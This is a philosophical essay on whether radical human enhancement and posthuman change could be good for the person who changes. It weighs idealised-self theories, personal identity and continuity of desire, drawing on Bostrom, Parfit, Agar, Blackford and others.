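Carlsmith considers letting people's own attitudes pick the right idealisation process. But their present attitudes may conflict or include mistakes about which process to trust. Using the attitudes they would have after idealisation is circular, and almost any process could pass that test, since a brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't produce a natural stopping point, because if ten copies of him think for a thousand years, he can always ask why it wasn't a hundred copies and a billion years.

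Carlsmith still sees some use in idealisation. Hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so they can agree that some choices would be mistakes for him. This resembles Yudkowsky's rule of acting only where extrapolated wishes converge. Where the selves disagree, Carlsmith thinks a person must partly *create* her values by choosing, because there may be no answer to discover. He treats idealised selves as advisers whom he may decide to ignore. When a friend was upset that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject it.

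He also trusts some advisers more than others. One is a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and watch how different choices turn out, but isn't much cleverer than he is. He trusts it partly because it is so ordinary, and trusts it less as he imagines it becoming stranger. A commenter on the essay adds that people risk more by deferring to any such process when their values are already settled. Someone with no firm convictions has little to lose, but Nora has at least one and could lose a great deal if the process talked her out of it.

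### Choosing by present values

Blackford argues that people have no real alternative to choosing by the values they have now. He doubts that any values have authority over people regardless of what they care about. He is criticising the writer Ted Chu, who wants humanity to serve cosmic evolution by creating superior beings beyond human understanding. Blackford asks why anybody should adopt such a goal if it doesn't serve, even indirectly, something they already value. Nora could likewise ask why she should adopt her successor's goals if they don't serve anything she already values.

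Blackford thinks that judging by present values still leaves room for deep change, because those values are flexible. Children want to grow up even though they sense that their priorities will change. Most adults don't want to keep exactly their present values forever, and some are dissatisfied with human limits, as Nora may be with her stiffening fingers. He therefore rejects Agar's suggestion that judging by human values must favour staying human.

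However, a person can be open to change without being open to every change. Nora might welcome strange new music but be appalled at the thought of coming to despise Ilse's playing. Gandhi could be open to new ideas and still refuse the pill that would make him want to kill. Blackford's rule lets them both distinguish changes they would welcome from those they would resist, provided they can tell in advance which kind they are getting.

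Usually they can't tell very far ahead, so he recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, with pauses to reassess and decide again. He also wants any changes to preserve people's empathy for one another. This condition suits Nora particularly well, because her desire was partly about other people from the start.

One of Blackford's own examples is awkward for his rule. He observes that if our ancestors had foreseen some of the changes in values we now welcome, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos, they might have prevented them. By his rule, they would apparently have been right to do so. He can reply that they might also have come to see their mistake, since many already valued fairness or kindness but hadn't thought through what these required. But then the rule relies on people's current values plus some idealisation, at least of the modest kind that shows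 people what those values imply.

### How much continuity would be enough

An idealised wish has a claim on Nora when it helps answer a question she has reason to ask. Rosati says something similar in a passage Shemmer quotes, where she writes that the informed self needn't be the same person in the ordinary sense, so long as its viewpoint addresses the concerns that led the actual person to look for a better viewpoint. Nora wants to know how to play better, what to do when her hands fail, and whether anything else could matter to her as much. She has reason to listen to a successor who can answer those questions, however odd the successor's own pastimes are.

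The successor's desire should keep a reason specific enough that Nora would notice if it were missing, if it is to count as a development of hers. The object may change, as it did when Nora moved from easy pieces to Beethoven, and so may the feeling, since her pleasure at fifty isn't quite the same as it was at twenty. But if the successor no longer cares about listening and responding to anyone, still calling what she does music does little to make her desire a development of Nora's.

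Nora, or someone close enough to her to be trusted, should also be able to follow how one desire led to the next. Suppose that at 120, with better hearing, she notices things in the inner parts she had always missed. At 200, she and her friends play pieces too difficult for unaided hands. At 300, they improvise by sharing musical ideas directly, without instruments. Today's Nora can't imagine how the last stage would feel, but she can see why someone who loves quartets might want it. If the next stage is a solitary art whose devotees find their old friends dull, she can reasonably say that the desire for it is no longer a continuation of hers.

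Each stage has to be justified by Nora's original reason as well as by the stage before it. Otherwise the desire could drift a little at a time, as Gandhi's did with the weaker pills. It would also help if different sequences of improvements led to similar results. If Nora would come to love the new art after one sequence and loathe it after another, she can't learn much from either result about what she wants now. If nearly every sequence she finds acceptable leads to more elaborate ways of playing with other people, she has good evidence that her own desire leads there.

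This continuity comes in degrees, and so does the authority it gives. Nora has a strong reason to listen to the woman of 120, some reason to listen to the woman of 300, and very little to listen to the solitary artist. The solitary art may still be magnificent, and Nora may decide to try it as an adventure, but that would be a new choice. If she would rather spend Thursday evening with the quartet, she hasn't misunderstood what she really wants.

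## Whether becoming posthuman could be good for the person who changes

The solitary artist who succeeds Nora might have a magnificent life that did Nora no good. Bostrom therefore separates his claim that some posthuman lives would be very good from his claim that becoming posthuman could be good for people alive now.

To show the gap between the two claims, Bostrom compares the composer Joseph Haydn with an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs. Suppose Haydn had the better life, even by Bloggs's own standards. If something turned Bloggs's body and mind into Haydn's, Bloggs would lose his memories, goals, skills and personality. There would be another Haydn, but Bloggs might not survive to benefit from the change. Even if he survived, he might have broken promises that mattered more to him than music, or lost the way of life he was trying to succeed in.

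### Could anyone last 200 years?

Walter Glannon (2002), in *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives*, argues that a much longer life would be undesirable even without such a drastic change. Harris (2002), in *A Response to Walter Glannon*, summarizes the argument as the claim that extending a person's biological life wouldn't extend their psychological life to match. On Bostrom's account, Glannon thinks people have a self-interested reason to care about a later stage of life only if memories and plans connect it with the present one. Glannon holds that these connections can't span 200 years or so. If he is right, a 30-year-old woman has no more self-interested reason to want to live to 250 than to want a stranger to.

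Bostrom replies that he can easily think of projects that would take him many hundreds of years. Old people often remember their early adulthood quite well, and better memory would remove the problem altogether. Glannon's argument also seems to imply that small children shouldn't want to grow up, since they have no plans for their forties and will forget being two.

Glannon's argument faces a further difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that a woman loses 1% of her remaining connections with her 30-year-old self every year. About half will be left after 70 years and 13% after 200. If a better memory cut the loss to 0.1% a year, 82% would be left after 200 years. But even at the faster rate, she shares 99% of her connections at 230 with the woman she will be at 231. She has as much reason to want another year as she ever had, so Glannon's argument doesn't give her a reason to stop extending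 her life at any age.

John Harris makes a similar point about a Methuselah with three successive identities, A, B and C. A wants to become B, who will remember being A. B wants to become C, who will remember being B but perhaps not A. Each has a good reason to keep living. Glannon could still say that a woman of 30 has little reason to make sacrifices now for her 250th year. That seems right, but a treatment that stopped her ageing would also give her all the years in between.

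### Does it have to be the same person?

The English philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that identity is what people should care about. In *Personal Identity and Rationality* (1982), he asks what follows for prudence if the Complex View is true. On this view, a person's survival consists in physical and psychological connections, with no further fact about whether the later person is really them.

In Parfit's best-known argument, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into a different body. Both people who wake up have his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. Yet what has happened to him doesn't seem nearly as bad as death. Parfit concludes that the psychological connections matter, and that identity doesn't matter in itself.

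If Parfit is right, the last premise of the case for fun theory, that the person will still be there to benefit, is slightly stronger than the case requires. Bloggs can instead ask how much of what he values in himself will continue. Bostrom similarly allows in his 2003 paper that people might be satisfied if parts of themselves flourished, even if they no longer counted as the same person.

Parfit's view can also count against enhancement. Proof that the man who woke up was still Bloggs would be little comfort if that man had Haydn's memories and personality. Psychological connections also come in degrees, so Bloggs may have a strong reason to want good things for a successor much like him but only a weak one if the successor is very different.

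### Bostrom's seven conditions

Bostrom thinks the case for saying that a person survives radical enhancement is strongest if:

- the changes add or improve capacities without sacrificing old ones
- they happen gradually, over a long time
- the person chooses each step freely and competently
- the new capacities still let the person use the old ones from time to time
- the person keeps their old memories and many of their basic desires and dispositions
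- the person keeps many of their old relationships
- the change fits their life story and their idea of who they are.

Suppose Bloggs is a 50-year-old bus driver who sings in a choir, and that he takes the following route towards Haydn's abilities and beyond.

| Age | Change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | His body stops ageing | His wife and friends may go on ageing |
| 80 | His memory improves greatly | He may lose the ability to forget a quarrel |
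| 120 | He hears music as well as Haydn did | He may be unable to enjoy the choir for its wrong notes |
| 200 | He gains musical abilities beyond any human's | He can't know beforehand what he is choosing |

This is much better for Bloggs than waking up as Haydn. At 200 he may still remember his bus route, and his interest in composing has grown out of the choir. Bostrom considers a longer healthy life the clearest case of a change that preserves identity. He compares it with a pardon that gives a condemned man 40 years to live instead of one day. The man may be stunned by the 14,610-fold rise in his life expectancy, but he doesn't cease to exist.

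However, if nobody else takes the first treatment, Bloggs will have an intact mind at 120 but none of his old relationships, because he will have outlived everyone he knew. Whether he meets that condition depends more on whether other people can have the treatment too than on what it does to him.

The condition that Bloggs gain new capacities without sacrificing others may be harder to meet than it sounds, because the parts of a mind depend on one another. The condition about his life story may be too easy to meet, since people can usually tell a story afterwards that makes sense of what happened to them. A better test would be to ask Bloggs at 50 whether he would recognise the story as his.

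Bostrom doesn't require a change to meet all seven conditions perfectly. He says we shouldn't hold technological change to a stricter standard than emigration, a new career or a religious conversion. That is fair for the first two or three steps. The fourth step is riskier than emigrating, because an emigrant can usually talk to people who have already moved, and can often come home.

### Is it like growing up?

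Bostrom compares becoming posthuman to growing up. Adults have far greater mental abilities than they had as babies, different emotions and almost no memory of infancy. On a generous account of identity, the baby survives these changes, and a person could survive becoming posthuman too. On a strict account, neither may survive, but losing identity in that sense can't be much of a misfortune, since nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up.

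This is a good argument against the view that great psychological change must be bad for the person who changes, but it doesn't show that any particular change would be good. Bostrom adds that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would think it a misfortune to remain human. Perhaps we would, but a change isn't good just because it is usual. Dementia is common among people in their nineties, and we don't pity those who escape it. Growing up is good for children because adult life has so much to offer them. The comparison therefore still relies on Bostrom's earlier argument that posthuman life would be good.

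It also matters that children can watch adults and ask them about adulthood, whereas there are no posthumans to ask yet. Bostrom notes that many religious people look forward to a radical transformation after death, but they usually trust a god to make sure it goes well.

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) bases a general objection on this lack of knowledge. Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can choose to try it because she likes flying and taking risks, and has heard that it is safe. Vaccari thinks people have no such reasons for becoming posthuman. Bostrom's claim requires people to imagine posthumans as beings like themselves, with values continuous with their own, and Vaccari argues that nothing guarantees this continuity. He concludes that the idea of posthumanity has no moral force, because something unknown can't be a reason.

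This objection is persuasive for emotions that nobody can imagine, but not for every posthuman capacity. Someone in excellent health at 150 would be posthuman by Bostrom's definition, and most people can easily see why she might like that.

Agar has a different objection to the comparison. His *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014) explains why parents shouldn't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however well the child argues for it. The adult the child will become will be better informed and may reject the choice. Most children also want to grow up, so they have some reason to accept that adult's authority.

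Agar says that adults who don't expect radical enhancement needn't care that some far cleverer successor would think their marriage worthless. But if they plan to become that successor, they return to the position of children, whose deepest commitments are only provisional. Anyone who planned a radical enhancement every century would never leave that position. The philosopher John Danaher calls this prospect perpetual childhood in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014).

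Agar is right that adults have more settled commitments to lose than children do. But his argument assumes that greater intelligence gives the later self the authority to judge the earlier self's affections. Nora's case suggested that an informed self has authority only if its judgments are based on something the person already cares about. Bloggs can plan to become much cleverer without agreeing to let his cleverer self decide whether his marriage was worthwhile.

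### Promises to other people

Bostrom accepts that some commitments could make becoming posthuman bad for a person. In his example, Mr Bloggs is so devoted to Mrs Bloggs that he would never go against one of her central wishes, and she strongly wants him not to become posthuman. If he became posthuman anyway, he might gain health and understanding but still be worse off overall, because he would have failed in what mattered most to him.

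Bostrom regards this as a special case. Some people have no commitment that strong, and most commitments don't forbid enhancement. A posthuman could finish a book or look after a friend more reliably than before.

This works less well for marriages than for books. Mrs Bloggs might have no objection to enhancement and still want a husband who needs her advice and laughs at the same jokes. A posthuman Bloggs could remember every anniversary and be endlessly patient with her, but she might feel that he was looking after her more as a nurse than as a husband. They could avoid this by changing together at roughly the same pace. But then what is good for him depends partly on what she wants for herself, which he can't decide for her.

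### Clovers and rhododendrons

Another objection is that a good life is always good for a particular kind of being. A clover gains nothing by turning into a rhododendron, because it would probably cease to exist, and a thriving rhododendron is no better off than a thriving clover. Likewise, being posthuman may be good for posthumans even if becoming posthuman wouldn't be good for any human.

Bostrom answers that plants have interests only metaphorically, much as a clock "needs" winding. People have literal interests, which depend partly on what they care about or would care about under certain conditions. A person also has no single function. A farmer may be a singer and a mother too, and may later become a shopkeeper. While she farms she ought to look after her crops, but that isn't a reason to remain a farmer. Similarly, being human gives her a reason to sleep, but no reason to refuse a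 change that would remove her need for sleep.

The sleep example works because people mostly value sleep for what it does. Somebody who loves her children doesn't regard that love as a need she would gladly lose. Bostrom agrees that a person's interests can give her a reason not to change in ways that would remove those interests, but he denies that human nature gives everyone an interest of this kind that rules out becoming posthuman.

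Bostrom considers what such a purpose might be. If it were to spread one's genes, the ideal life for a man today might consist of donating as much sperm as possible to fertility clinics. No moral philosopher recommends such a life. If the purpose were to develop one's reason, as philosophers in Aristotle's tradition have held, greater intelligence would serve it very well. Bostrom also rejects the argument, made by some enthusiasts, that it is human nature to overcome every limit. Human nature includes much that is cruel or stupid, so being part of it is no reason to think something good.

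In *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, Goldin (2026) asks how anyone could know what the human essence is, if people have a duty to preserve it. Opponents of enhancement need an answer, because without one they can't tell which changes would destroy the essence. Bloggs, though, could refuse to change without any theory of human nature, because he only needs to know that he would lose something he loves.

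### Agar's case for staying near human limits

Agar, who accepts moderate enhancement but rejects the radical kind, bases his best argument on losses like this.

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar defends what he calls species-relativism. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) describes this as the view that an experience that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. Agar expects radical enhancement to create beings outside the human species, whose lives may therefore lack what humans value. His precautionary approach also requires enthusiasts for enhancement to show that they can avoid the bad outcomes.

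In a 2010 review of the book, Jamie Bronstein agrees that there is no evidence posthumans would share our values. She notes that chimpanzees are our close relatives, but few people take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair.

The part about species is the weakest. Agar defines a species as a population whose members can breed with one another, and expects enhanced and unenhanced people to stop having children together. Blackford replies that the barrier would be mainly psychological, and perhaps no greater than those between cultures and social classes. He also doubts that there are enough universal human values to settle the question, since people already disagree so much about how to live. The precautionary argument also leaves out the risks of refusing enhancement, such as the certainty of ageing for people who turn down a treatment for it.

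*Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) makes a stronger case that doesn't depend on species. McBain (2014), in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, explains that Agar separates the external goods an ability brings from the internal goods of having and using it. A runner's prize money is external, since she could have got it another way, but the experience of running well is internal. Greater abilities keep producing more external goods, but Agar thinks the internal goods increase up to a point and then decline, as people lose the ability to imagine what the activity would be like.

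He calls this kind of accurate imagining veridical engagement. Anyone who has kicked a ball has some idea of what it is like to be Lionel Messi. Chess fans can follow Garry Kasparov's notes on his games, and he was once a beginner too. But nobody can think like Deep Blue, the computer that beat him, which examined 200 million positions a second. Machines can often supply superhuman results without anyone having to become superhuman.

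Agar also thinks radical enhancement would weaken people's hold on their own past. People reconstruct memories using their present knowledge and interests. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher applies this to a 120-kilometre bicycle ride he was proud of. A radically enhanced successor might find the ride no more worth remembering than a walk in the park. The successor could look up the facts of his earlier life and still feel little connection with the person who lived it.

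Finally, someone for whom becoming posthuman was a mistake may be unable to see that afterwards. According to the review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Agar compares the change to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. In the film, aliens take over people's minds, and the victims keep all their memories. They feel much better without love or ambition and set about converting everybody else, but their contentment is no evidence that the change was good for the people they used to be.

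Agar says there is nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee, but he thinks it would be imprudent for him to become either, given what he cares about now, including the people he loves and the fiction of Jane Austen. His argument therefore doesn't require him to prove that posthuman lives are worse than human ones.

### Replies to Agar

In *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), Danaher objects that Agar mostly explains what people find interesting rather than showing what is good for them. He also questions Agar's suggestion that people would care less about a 262-mile marathon for runners with tiny machines in their blood to carry extra oxygen. Danaher can imagine both sprinting and running for a long time, so he sees no great difficulty in combining them. A very long life may be easy to imagine in the same way.

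Even the chess example is unclear, because people can evidently value some things well beyond their own abilities. When the AI company DeepMind published some games by its program AlphaZero in 2017, strong players studied them enthusiastically and borrowed ideas from them. They could see that the moves were beautiful even though they couldn't calculate as the program did.

Bostrom doubts that greater abilities would spoil simpler pleasures. Someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs or birdsong, and posthumans could create new art and find harder problems. The Notre Dame reviewer sees no reason why brilliant descendants should be bored, since they could look for problems that suited them. He also wonders whether someone in the eighteenth century could have used Agar's argument to condemn computers.

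These replies make it less likely that a posthuman would have nothing to enjoy, but they don't fully answer Agar. Computers changed what people could do far more than whom they loved. And a posthuman Bloggs might still enjoy his wife's company, but only in the way he enjoys a folk song, which is not quite the relationship she wanted when she married him.

Danaher also asked why people couldn't change gradually, with each stage strongly connected to the one before. Agar answered that dementia is often gradual too, and that people should still try to prevent it. He is right that going slowly can't make a bad result good. But dementia takes away the ability to judge the change and stop it, whereas someone who enhances her memory can spend thirty years finding out whether she likes the result.

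*Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) develops the gradual approach into a plan. Each generation would improve only moderately on the last, and once that had become normal, the next could decide whether to go further. If each generation raised some ability by 10%, that ability would more than double after eight generations, or about 200 years, although nobody would have gone more than 10% beyond their parents.

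Brennan adds that no enhancement may take a person far beyond their own starting point, which he measures from the age of two onwards. Larger changes must therefore come before birth or in early childhood, when there is little settled identity to disrupt. If the only available next step is radical, he says, people shouldn't take it. He makes an exception for someone who has been left behind by an enhanced society and wants to catch up. Such a person might choose to end their old self, after an assessment like those some countries require for voluntary euthanasia.

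This plan avoids most of Agar's objections by giving up the claim Bostrom wanted to defend. It would produce posthumans, but the adults who started it wouldn't be among them. Brennan's limit may be too strict for people who live a very long time. If Bloggs has had forty years to get used to his better memory, it seems odd to measure his next step from what he was like as a small boy.

Agar himself says that his argument about identity gives no reason to reject radical life extension. He has other worries about it, including that people with a thousand years to lose would become terrified of accidents. But plenty of young people with sixty years to lose still ride motorcycles. Bloggs therefore has a good reason to accept the first treatment at 50, especially if Mrs Bloggs can have it too. He can put off deciding about the musical abilities until he is nearly 200, when he will know whether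 he still likes singing in the choir.
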